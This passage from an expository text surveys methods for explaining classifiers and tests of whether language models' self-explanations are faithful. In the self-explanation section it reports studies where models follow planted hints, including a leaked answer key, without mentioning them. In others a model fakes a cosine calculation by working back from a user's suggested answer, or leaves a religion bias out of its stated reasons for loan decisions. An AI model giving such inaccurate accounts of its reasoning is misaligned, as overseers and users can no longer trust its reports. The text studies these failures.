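Developers can tie an explanation more closely to a classifier by querying it on altered inputs, tracing which of its internal units affected the output, or building a classifier that has to compute its label from the reasons given in the explanation. For some simpler classifiers, they can derive the reasons exactly.

### Imitating the classifier around one input

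LIME needs only the ability to run the classifier. For a photograph, it greys out random sets of patches of similar pixels, and its linear model g predicts the classifier's probability for the label from which patches are still visible. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where z is an altered photograph, z′ is its list of visible patches, and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) gives more weight to photographs close to the original x. A cap on the number of patches in g keeps the explanation short.

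The invented classifier in the grebe example relied on water. Its three attributes (water, red eye and white neck) can be present or absent in eight combinations. If all eight combinations get equal weight, the best linear fit gives water a coefficient of 0.78 and the other two 0.04 each. LIME would therefore cite the water, which the formula based on bird facts ranked last.

*Why Should I Trust You?* describes a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. An explainer that worked from facts about Christianity and atheism would be very unlikely to mention that word.

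LIME's explanations are limited to what its patches or words can express. If a classifier labels a picture "retro" because the whole picture has a sepia tint, no set of patches will convey that. The linear fit can also be poor when the classifier's output changes in a complicated way near the input, though users can detect this from the size of the error. LIME also needs many queries to the classifier. In 2016, explaining one output of a large image network took about ten minutes.

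Explaining a model behind a paid interface costs money. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculate that explaining 50 outputs of GPT-4o, with 1,000 altered inputs each, takes 50,000 queries and more than $100. They propose explaining a cheap model instead, if it passes two checks.

The user runs one check once per task, on up to 50 inputs for which both models give the same answer. For each input, LIME or a similar method produces one explanation from the cheap model and one from the expensive model. The user measures how well each explanation predicts the expensive model's outputs on altered inputs, and calculates

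d = q(cheap) − 0.9 q(expensive),

where q is the share of correct predictions. If the shares are 0.88 and 0.92, d is 0.05. The cheap model passes if a 95% confidence interval for the average of d lies entirely above zero. The other check applies to every new input: if the two models disagree about the answer, the user pays for an explanation of the expensive model.

This worked well on average. On sentence sentiment tasks, explanations from a small Qwen model predicted GPT-4o's outputs on altered inputs 89.6% of the time, compared with 91.7% for GPT-4o's own explanations. On exam questions, the figures were 80.8% and 88.0%. Nearly 99% of the approvals in the task-level check were correct. Liu and colleagues report a cost saving of 90.5% for GPT-4o, but their cost ratios seem to support that figure only for the best cheap model, run free on the user's own hardware. For the average cheap model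 with paid access, the ratios imply a saving of about 83%.

The checks are better at ensuring that explanations are right on average than that each one is right. Suppose the classifier that takes more compute relies on the water, and the one that takes less relies on the red eye. Any photograph of a red-eyed grebe on water passes the check on the label. The task-level check should reject the pair, because the second model's explanations would predict the wrong outputs whenever the water is missing. But if the two models differ in this way on only 3% of photographs, the average hardly changes, so the pair can pass and those photographs get the wrong reasons.

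That may be acceptable when the explanations only guide a later step. Liu and colleagues added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompts until its accuracy fell below 80%, then used the explanations to identify harmful examples and removed them. Accuracy on the sentiment task rose to 94.0% with the cheap explanations and 94.2% with the expensive ones, compared with 87.1% after random deletions.

A developer can also train one surrogate for a whole task. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, built one that splits a text into sentences and compares each with a set of prototypes, which are typical sentences from the training data. In a hotel review, a sentence about a spotless room might have a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness. If that prototype has a weight of 0.95 for "positive", the sentence adds 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.87 to the positive score. The surrogate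 adds up these contributions for each class and outputs the class with the highest total.

This arithmetic is exactly how the surrogate reaches its label, but only a hypothesis about how the language model reaches its own. The surrogate and the language model agreed on 89.6% of labels on average, and on as few as 70% for one model and dataset. Removing the most important sentences lowered the language model's probability by about 0.19 on average, compared with 0.14 for the best of the older methods. The surrogate's training also used scores for how much each word mattered to the language model, and the usual way of getting those scores needs access to the language model's internals.

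### Writing text from the units that mattered

Wojciechowski and colleagues get their reasons from inside an image classifier. Their pipeline, which needs no human-written explanations and no change to the classifier, has five steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record the activation of every neuron.
2. Use LRP, the method that traces an output back through the network, to find the ten neurons that contributed most to the label.
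3. For each of these neurons, find the training images that activate it most strongly and have a captioning program describe in a phrase what they share.
4. Divide the photograph into a three-by-three grid and list the cells where the neuron was active.
5. Give the label, phrases and positions to GPT-4, which turns them into sentences.

For a photograph labelled "lakeside", the result cited water in the lower half, mountains in the upper half and walkways at the bottom.

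Annotators then covered the parts of each picture that an explanation mentioned, up to half of the image. The label changed in 88% of cases with the pipeline's explanations, 60% with those from NLX-GPT, which generates explanations without tracing the classifier, and 50% with plain captions. In another test, annotators read an explanation and picked up to five neurons from a captioned list, and the researchers switched those neurons off. The label changed 66% of the time with the pipeline's explanations and about 20% with the others.

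Both comparisons probably make the pipeline look better than it is. Its explanations are much longer, so annotators may have covered more of the picture. The explanations also reuse phrases from the neuron list, which makes the right neurons easier to pick. Still, a 66% change rate from switching off at most five neurons is good evidence that the cited neurons mattered. The classifier was small and only 41% accurate, so it is unclear whether five neurons would matter as much in a stronger network.

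The method is weakest at the two steps that use language. When people checked GPT-4's text against the data it came from, 8% of the texts contained something invented and 44% left something out, though some omission is expected because the instructions asked for a summary. The neuron captions can also be wrong, because a caption describes what an observer sees in common across a set of images. If a neuron responds to ripples, but the training images that activate it most strongly all show ducks, the caption may well be "ducks", and the explanation will cite an animal that the network was not detecting.

 

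If a neuron responds to ripples, but the training images that activate it most strongly all show ducks, its caption may well be "ducks". The explanation will then cite ducks, which the network was not detecting.

The choice of vocabulary can cause the same problem. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) names a classifier's concepts from a list of 25 that a language model writes for each class. Such a list would have no name for the planted white dot.

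Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, skip the captions and measure how strongly each neuron counts for or against a proposition, such as "the image shows a 3". They treat the neuron's activations on a sample of images as evidence that updates a probability distribution over those images. The strength is then

½ log [ (odds of the proposition after the update) / (odds before it) ],

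which is half a weight of evidence, the quantity used to score the grebe's red eye. In a network that reads handwritten digits, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. The network's answer changed every time for all digits except 1. Turning the answer into a particular digit worked only about 60% of the time for most digits. Such pushes can take the network far outside its normal range, so the test has the same weakness as covering a bird's eye with a grey square.

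### Classification by description

Instead of explaining a finished classifier, a developer can build one that uses the reasons to compute the label. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 for useful features for recognising each class in a photo. They then used CLIP, the model that scores how well a text matches an image, to compute

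s(c, x) = (1/|D(c)|) Σ φ(d, x),

where D(c) is the list of descriptors for class c and φ(d, x) is the match between descriptor d and image x. The class with the highest average becomes the label. For one food picture on the Menon and Vondrick project page, "a dish of seafood" scored 28.5 and "marinated in citrus juice" 27.6, and the average for ceviche was 28.2. Cannoli averaged 25.5.

Using descriptors raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by 3 to 5 percentage points over using the class name alone. The descriptor lists are also easy to edit. GPT-3's list for "wedding" included a groom in a tuxedo, and adding other clothing, such as a kimono, improved accuracy on weddings from other cultures. Menon and Vondrick call the method "explainable by construction" because a user can see which descriptors scored highest. They say this lets us know that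 the model predicted "tiger" because it detected stripes.

However, CLIP scores the whole phrase "tiger, which has stripes" rather than "stripes" alone. Menon and Vondrick included the class name because descriptors are often relative. For example, a mouse's long tail is shorter than an elephant's short one. With the class name in the text, a high score may come from the stripes or from the word "tiger".

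*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this by replacing the descriptors with random words and character strings, so that CLIP received texts like "waffle, which has foot loud". The table gives accuracy in percent for one version of CLIP.

| Text added to the class name | Average of eight datasets | Birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.34 | 51.28 |
| Descriptors for that class | 58.56 | 52.47 |
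| Random words and characters | 58.57 | 52.38 |
| Descriptors for another class | 55.03 | 52.52 |

Random text helped as much as real descriptors. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging, since many slightly different texts containing "waffle" give a steadier estimate of what a waffle looks like than a single text does. When they used only the best-matching descriptor for each class, accuracy over eleven datasets was slightly lower than with the class name alone. It should have worked well if descriptors were strong evidence.

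The bird column is especially strong evidence against treating the descriptors as explanations, because swapping the lists between species made no difference to accuracy. A system with swapped lists would cite some other bird's field marks as its reasons for identifying a Western Grebe.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose each match score is the sum of a part n(c, x) that comes from the class name and a part a(d, x) that comes from the descriptor. Then

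s(c, x) = n(c, x) + average of a(d, x).

Suppose "Western Grebe" contributes 27 and its descriptors an average of 0.4, while "Common Loon" contributes 25 and its descriptors 0.7. The loon's descriptors fit the picture better, but the model picks the grebe, by 27.4 to 25.7. The explanation then lists the grebe's descriptors with scores of around 27, as if the descriptors accounted for those scores. The arithmetic is faithful, because the displayed numbers did determine the label, but the words attached to the numbers are misleading.

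The descriptors can still affect CLIP's labels despite the random-word result. Giving classes the wrong descriptors lowered accuracy by an average of 3.5 points over the eight datasets, so CLIP responds to the content of the text. Real descriptors also changed more of CLIP's labels than random words did, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Adding real descriptors to random words and a general category such as "food" raised average accuracy from 59.5% to 60.2%. To test whether a cited descriptor affected the label of a particular photograph, a user could replace it with random words and check whether the label changes.

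Later work mostly supports the pessimistic reading. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) found on eight datasets that large sets of attributes written by language models performed almost the same as random words. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) reported that CLIP relies on the label far more than on details such as "blue eyes". *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that clear differences between good and bad descriptors disappeared when the text included the class names again. These results are consistent with the fall to 15.5% that Gare and colleagues measured when they removed the class names.

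Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) make the best case for descriptors in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* They let the class name appear in only one text per class, so the gain can't come from repeating it. CLIP first picks a few candidate classes by name. The method then uses a few labelled pictures of each class to choose up to five descriptions that separate these candidates. For example, "sailing through the air" separates an albatross from a penguin, but "is a seabird" does not. Compared with using the language model's own lists, this raised accuracy from 51.8% to 53.8% on birds and from 62.0% to 62.6% on ImageNet.

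Well-chosen descriptions can help this classifier, though the labelled pictures probably account for part of the gain. An accurate explanation would be that the name narrowed the choice to a few birds and the descriptions helped the classifier decide between them.

Concept bottleneck models avoid class names. They first score a fixed set of concepts, such as "red eye", and compute the label from those scores alone. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) says their explanations are faithful only if the model detects the concepts properly and each score contains information about only its own concept. Failing the second condition is called leakage. For instance, a red-eye score of 0.83 rather than 0.81 might encode the species, and the final step could use that.

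*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by replacing a model's concept scores with values that reflect only the known concepts. Because this corrects detection errors, it should improve accuracy if the model uses only those concepts. It improved accuracy for three of the designs tested but sharply lowered it for a fourth, LF-CBM, which had evidently been using other information in its scores. Leakage also varies by dataset. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a design called VLG-CBM leaked heavily on photographs of celebrities but little or not at all on birds.

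### Exact reasons from a formula for the class

For some classifiers, we can write a logical formula that is true of exactly the inputs the classifier assigns to a class. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) combines this formula with the facts of an individual case. The result, called the complete reason, is the weakest condition that guarantees the label using only facts true of the case, joined by "and" and "or".

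Suppose a small decision tree first checks for water (W). If there is water, it outputs "Western Grebe" when the bird has a red eye (E). If there is no water, it outputs "Western Grebe" when the black cap extends below the eye (C). Following the paths that end in "Western Grebe" gives the class formula

Δ = (W and E) or (not W and C).

The photograph shows water, a red eye and a low cap. The obvious explanation is the path that the tree followed, "because there is water and the eye is red". To get the complete reason, we take each fact in turn and require two things: the formula must hold with the fact as it is, and either the fact must be true or the formula must hold without it. With water, Δ reduces to E, and without water it reduces to C. So the step for water gives

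E and (W or C).

Repeating the step for the eye and the cap changes nothing, so the complete reason is "because the eye is red, and there is water or a low cap". The water looks essential on the path, but removing it would not change the label.

Sufficient reasons and necessary reasons are two shorter kinds of explanation. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the label, here either the red eye with the water or the red eye with the cap. A necessary reason is a condition that must stay true to keep the guarantee. The necessary reasons here are the red eye and "water or a low cap", so changing the label without changing the eye requires removing both the water and the cap. The two kinds of reason correspond to the two readings of "because it has a red eye" that sufficiency and comprehensiveness test separately.

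The complete reason depends on both the class formula and the case. For a bird on dry land with the same eye and cap, the complete reason changes to "because the cap is low, and there is no water or the eye is red". A classifier that responded only to water would give the original photograph the complete reason "because there is water".

The method needs an extension for features with more than two values, because explanations that use the exact facts can be needlessly specific. In one of Darwiche's examples, a decision tree uses age and body mass index (BMI). For a person aged 42 with a BMI of 28, the complete reason only repeats the ranges that contain those values. The "general reason" is more informative: the person is at least 18 with a BMI of at least 27, or at least 40 with a BMI of at least 25.

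The method handles decision trees, random forests that decide by majority vote, Bayesian network classifiers, and some neural networks, such as those whose inputs and units take only the values 0 and 1. By 2023, researchers had converted networks of this kind with hundreds of inputs, but these are much smaller than modern image classifiers. Once the formula is in a suitable form, computing the complete reason takes time proportional to the formula's size. Converting it to that form can be the slow step, and finding the shortest sufficient reason is computationally hard even for a decision tree.

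Exact reasons can also be strange. For one network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones in 256-pixel images, three particular pixels being white was a sufficient reason for "0", meaning that the network gave that label to any image with those pixels white, regardless of the rest. This is useful to someone looking for flaws in the network, but few people would accept it as a reason for calling something a zero.

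"Exact" here refers to how the label depends on the inputs. Two classifiers that give the same label to every possible input have the same class formulas, and so the same complete reasons, even if their internal steps differ. For photographs, a detector has to supply the "red eye" input to the tree above. If the detector's output is based on the species or the background instead of the eye, the complete reason is still exact about the tree but wrong about the system as a whole.

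### When each option is worth its cost

| Option | Access needed | Main cost | Where it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Ability to query the model | Hundreds or thousands of queries per explanation | Audits and disputed cases |
| Cheap model as stand-in | Queries for the checks, plus a cheap model | Errors in individual cases | Large batches where average quality is enough |
| Text from influential units | The network's internals | Captioning the neurons, and checking the text | Debugging an image classifier |
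| Classification by description | Freedom to choose the classifier | Testing whether the descriptors matter | New systems whose users want to edit the criteria |
| Complete reasons | A formula for each class | Deriving the formula | Important decisions based on a modest number of clear features |

A bank that scores loan applications on twenty features has little reason to settle for an approximate explanation if a decision tree or a small forest is accurate enough. With either model, the bank can state exactly which facts guaranteed a refusal and which changes would have reversed it. A developer with a large image network can't do this, and would probably do best to trace the influential units and then confirm their influence by masking parts of the picture.

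A bird identification app doesn't need most of this. Its users mainly want to learn what a Western Grebe looks like, and a sentence generator with a good field guide can describe one. If the app also presents the sentence as the classifier's reason, the developer can easily test that claim by blurring the bird's red eye in the photo and running the classifier again.

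## When a language model explains its own answer

A user can show a general-purpose language model a photograph, get the answer "Western Grebe", and ask why. The model might reply that the bird has a red eye. The same network produces both the label and the reason. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) call such a reason a self-explanation in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*.

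Like a separate explainer, a language model has both class-level information, learned from human text, about which reasons usually accompany an answer, and instance-level information from the photograph. It can therefore write a convincing sentence about a red eye whether or not the eye affected the label.

The earlier argument about two classifiers doesn't apply here, because it assumed that the explainer stays the same when the classifier changes. Swapping one language model for another changes the explainer too. A language model can also use information that most separate explainers lack. When it writes a new word, it can draw on intermediate values it computed for earlier words, including some that led to its answer, so its explanation could depend on how it reached that answer.

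It also matters whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. Reasoning models write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so the answer can depend on it. Even then, the chain of thought may leave out something that influenced the answer.

### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can test for such omissions by planting a reason and checking whether the model's text mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) did this with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without hints, then again with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong option. If a model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it.

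| Hint | Influenced answers | Reasoning relies on the hint (strict judge) | Reasoning acknowledges the hint (looser procedure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
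| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

(The sixth hint moved the wrong option to first place. It changed few answers, and Young left it out of these figures.)

In the strict method, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. By this measure, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases where it influenced the answer, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's size barely predicted its rate of acknowledgment. The looser method counted any reasoning with a telltale phrase, such as a mention of what the professor believed, as an acknowledgment and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The two methods differ by 43 points on the professor hint, probably because the reasoning often mentions the professor and then gives other reasons for the answer.

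Some switches must have happened by chance, and omitting a hint that had no effect is not a flaw in an explanation. Chance switches matter most for the hint about an earlier conversation, which changed only about 11% of answers. Other researchers have found that models switch answers for unrelated reasons 1% to 5% of the time. Even if the rate were 5% and a third of those switches were to the hinted option, removing them would raise the 35.5% only to about 42%, still the lowest in the table.

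Early versions of this test gave worse results. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), where older models such as GPT-3.5 wrote reasoning that supported the suggested answer but left out the suggestion. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts. One of their questions asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The right answer is Mississippian, but a model may switch to Hohokam if the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks so. In one response, the reasoning favoured Mississippian and then deferred to the professor. Another response gave only a textbook-style reason, falsely linking the Hohokam to temple mounds.

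DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the professor's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for the ordinary DeepSeek model. When a black square marked the right option in a series of examples and a possibly wrong one in the final question, R1 described the square's influence only 25% of the time. When a user objected and asked "Are you sure?", hardly any model attributed its change of answer to the objection.

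Chua and Evans suspect that training is partly responsible. Developers often train a model using a second model that scores whole responses by how much people would like them. The scoring model can't detect that a hint changed the answer, so a sentence about deferring to a professor may look like confusion. Chua and Evans couldn't get the real scoring models, so they had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, and it strongly preferred responses that left out the hint. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the general problem with training on plausibility.

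Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used the six kinds of hint that Young later adapted. By Young's account, it found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young got 74.8% for R1 and suggests that the gap comes from more explicit hints, a different judge and possible updates to the model. R1 has therefore scored 39%, 59% and 74.8% on similar tests. I would not rely much on any single rate, and developers have since released stronger models. Comparing models or hints within one study is safer.

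The final answer, which is what users usually read, leaves out more than the chain of thought does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used keywords to check both for mentions of the hint in 10,506 cases where the hint had influenced the model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint and the final answer didn't. The reverse happened in 0.5%. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Part of this gap may be harmless, because the prompts asked the models to select an option without asking for an explanation. Even so, a user who sees only the final answer in these cases won't see the hint mentioned.

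All of Young's hints pointed to wrong options, which may have made the hints easier to notice. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, while solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Planted hints, like the dot in the grebe photographs, are also probably easier to report than the many weak influences on an ordinary answer.

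### Influences that nobody planted

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (*Biases in the Blind Spot*, 2026) looked for factors that influenced a model's hiring, loan and university admission decisions but went unmentioned in its reasoning. They had a language model read 30 applications for each task and propose factors that might matter. For each factor, that model wrote two versions of many applications, one with the factor and one without, and the model under test decided on both. They recorded a hidden influence if the decisions shifted significantly in one direction and the reasoning cited the factor in at most 30% of the pairs whose decision changed.

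They found such influences in seven models. QwQ-32B, for example, chose to interview candidates with better Spanish about 4 percentage points more often and rarely gave Spanish as a reason. Spanish did not meet the definition in the other six models because they cited it too often.

In the main example, Claude Sonnet 4 considered two versions of a loan application that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, the versions with a minority religion were approved 3.7 percentage points more often, and the reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs whose decision changed.

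The problem is smaller than that last figure suggests. The reported significance level implies that the decision changed in roughly 350 pairs. A net gain of 3.7 points is about 92 applications, so around 220 changes favoured the minority religion and 130 went the other way. If those 130 were mostly noise, then about 130 of the 220 were probably noise too, and a faithful model would have cited religion in only about a quarter of those 350 pairs. The reasoning still seems to have left religion out about half the time when it mattered, but a single pair of applications can't show that religion decided that loan.

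### How a model adds 36 and 59

In hint studies, researchers infer a model's reasons from its behaviour. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), researchers at Anthropic instead examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke it into "features", units that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6, and traced which features contributed to an answer.

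To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. The explanation was right that the model combined 6 and 9, but the trace showed a different method from the carrying taught in school.

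The researchers think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition and to add in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which mostly describe the school method. It learned to add as training adjusted its weights until it got sums right, which didn't require the school method. The explanation still has perfect output fidelity for this sum, since carrying the 1 also gives 95.

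*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used a different way of tracing and found features for the ones digit and the tens digit of a sum in Llama 3.1 8B, so the traced method isn't unique to one model. The Anthropic researchers also tested the feature for "6 plus 9" in a journal citation, where their model used it to predict the year 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Their way of tracing doesn't capture some of the computation, especially how the model selects which earlier words to use, so they may have missed a step.

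They also traced a case where a hint shaped the model's reasoning. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly, and then multiply it by 5. In the prompt, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the trace showed that it had divided 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to match. When the problem needed the square root of 0.64 instead, the model did compute it, and a wrong suggestion didn't change the result.

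### Comparing explanations with internal states

Tracing one answer by hand takes a lot of work. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, propose a procedure that can handle thousands of explanations:

1. A second language model extracts the concepts c₁, …, c_p that an explanation e gives as reasons.
2. An interpretability method gives each concept a score I(cᵢ) for its role in the part of the network that matters for the answer.
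3. The faithfulness of the explanation is the share of concepts with a positive score,

F(x, e) = (1/p) Σ 1[I(cᵢ) > 0].

Researchers tested whether a model's explanations were faithful on questions that need two steps. To name the country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model can first find the director, Ingmar Bergman, and then his country, Sweden. Bergman is the link between the steps, and a good explanation should mention him. To check whether the model represented Bergman internally, the researchers took internal values from the position of the word "Persona", inserted them into a separate prompt, and had the model describe what the values represented. If the description named the link given in the explanation, they counted the explanation as faithful.

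In one example, a model was asked for the father of the spouse of Carol Chomsky. It correctly answered William Chomsky, but explained that Carol Chomsky's husband was Morris Halle and that Halle's father was William Chomsky. Her husband was Noam Chomsky. The model's internal values produced descriptions of Noam Chomsky, none of which mentioned Halle, so the explanation scored 0. It would have passed a common behavioural test, which adds a phrase to the question (here "the spouse of") and checks whether the explanation takes account of it.

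The low score seems right, but the case is weaker evidence about how the model found its answer. The internal values came from the end of the name "Carol Chomsky", and the surname alone could bring up Noam Chomsky, the most famous person who has it. The model may have reached "William Chomsky" through the surname too, without working out who was married to whom.

The table shows how often each pattern occurred when three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model answered correctly.

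| Link in the explanation | What the internal values described | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The same link | 40.3% | 54.0% | 62.4% |
| Right | Something else | 17.7% | 20.0% | 15.3% |
| Wrong | The same wrong link | 8.1% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| Wrong or missing | The right link | 6.1% | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Wrong or missing | Neither link | 27.8% | 14.9% | 12.8% |

Bhan and colleagues call the second row the "explainer parrot". The model gives the right answer and the right reason, but they found no sign that it used that reason. This resembles the sentence that cited a red eye when the classifier had responded to water. In the largest model, about one in seven correct answers falls in this row.

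Some of the explanations labeled as parroting may have been mislabeled. The researchers examined only one position in the text and seven layers of the network, so a link could have been present elsewhere or in a form that their method couldn't put into words. Finding a link also doesn't prove that the model used it. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) studied a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that had learned to find a given digit of a number in another base. The network contained the intermediate quantities of the textbook formula, but the route that the paper's researchers traced to the answer didn't carry them.

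For classification tasks, Bhan and colleagues used a stronger test. They gradually removed a concept, such as "financial markets", from the network's internal values and measured whether the probability of the label fell. (Their formula counts a positive slope as support, but a fall in probability would give a negative slope, so they presumably mean the size of the fall.) Bigger models did not always give more faithful explanations. On news articles that the models classified correctly, average faithfulness was 54.6% for the smallest Gemma, 96.0% for the middle one and 74.0% for the largest. On legal clauses, it was between 53% and 59% for all three.

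### Asking the model to test its own explanation

Someone without access to a model's internals can check whether its explanation agrees with its behaviour. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a model reads a résumé and answers that the candidate is not a good fit for a senior software job. In a new session, the user asks the model to change at most five words of the résumé so that it would recommend the candidate. In a third session, the user submits the edited résumé. If the model answers yes, the edit passes the self-consistency check. The sessions have to be separate because otherwise the model might answer yes only because the user had asked for an edit that would lead to that answer.

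They also tested two other kinds of explanation. In one, the model lists the words it needs to classify a text. In the other, it blacks those words out itself. Either kind passes if the model can no longer classify the text once those words are hidden. No kind of explanation was best in every case. On film reviews, edits worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and blacked-out text for Falcon 40B.

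Passing the test shows that the explanation correctly predicted what the model would do with one new input. That is useful to a job applicant who wants to know what to change, but it doesn't show that the model used any information about its own computation. As Madsen and colleagues point out, a model that imitates people well enough at both classifying and editing will pass anyway. For example, changing "excellent" to "terrible" in a film review would reverse the verdict of almost any competent model. A model that blacked out the entire review would also pass without explaining anything. The false explanation of 36 + 59 would pass too, since the school method correctly predicts the new sum whichever digit the user changes.

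A failed faithfulness test is harder to interpret, because a different prompt might have produced a better explanation. Madsen and colleagues still think it is a serious problem if one natural prompt produces unfaithful explanations, since ordinary users can't tell which prompts are reliable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation may itself change how a model decides, and that answers vary between runs, so a single run is weak evidence.

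Newer and larger models do better on these checks. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that each doubling of a model's size was associated with a 12-point rise in how often its edits changed its own answer. Larger models' edits also overlapped more with the words people had marked as important. The study treats the higher rate as greater faithfulness, but larger models may just know more about film reviews. One test would be to have a second, equally capable model write the edits. If those edits changed the first model's answers just as often, the first model would have no special advantage in explaining itself.

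### Can a model report on its own internal states?

A language model would have what philosophers call privileged access if it could report something about its computation that an outside observer couldn't work out from the same visible evidence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example of privileged access. You can tell you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you say.

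Some experiments suggest that models have a little ability to introspect. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work by Binder and colleagues in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test, which added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Since the pattern never appears in the text, a correct report can't come from reading the conversation.

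Lindsey sets four strict conditions for calling a model's report about its own state introspective. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not be able to infer the state from its own earlier output, and it must have registered the state internally before reporting it. An ordinary explanation of a bird label would probably not meet the third condition, because once a model has written "Western Grebe", it can infer "red eye" from the name.

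*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested the second condition by disturbing a model's internal values while leaving the text unchanged. The model had to report whether its values had been disturbed and at which position. The researchers found internal components that influenced both reports, which is good evidence that such reports can depend on internal states. But detecting something unusual at a certain position is much simpler than reporting which of many ordinary influences produced an answer.

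Other apparent successes have turned out to need no introspection. One model seemed able to report its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, later work showed that the report followed the style of the text the model had just written, which anyone could read. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for grammar. When models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. The book-length overview calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, and notes that people have the same trouble. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably had not caused them.

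Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel make a different objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). Several teams have trained models to describe internal values and found that a model describes its own better than another model does. But the other model first has to learn to translate an unfamiliar internal format, so the advantage may come from compatibility, and they don't count it as evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. I think they are right not to call it introspection, but that matters less for explanations. If a model's internal format helps it report accurately which factor produced an answer, the user still benefits.

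The most relevant evidence concerns rules that models learn without seeing them stated. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* cites several studies in which researchers trained a model on examples that followed a hidden rule, and the model could sometimes state the rule. Training can improve this ability. If it extended to ordinary decisions, a model that had learned to label any bird on water a Western Grebe might be able to report that it relied on the water. Sampling the model's choices would be easier, though. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that where a model reports the weights behind its choices, an observer who can sample enough of those choices can estimate the same weights without asking.

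## What users learn from such explanations and how they respond

Suppose a bird identification app labels a photograph "Western Grebe" and adds "because it has a red eye". If the explainer works from good bird data, the user can get two things from the sentence:

- What the label means and what evidence normally supports it. Someone who has never heard of a Western Grebe learns that the species has a red eye and can look for one on the next bird.
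- Something to check. If the bird in the photograph plainly has a brown eye, the explainer is wrong about the photograph, and the label may be wrong too.

The sentence does not tell the user:

- What the classifier relied on. The eye classifier and the water classifier came with the same sentence.
- How the classifier will treat a changed input. A user who expects a grebe on dry land to keep its label will be wrong if the classifier relied on water.
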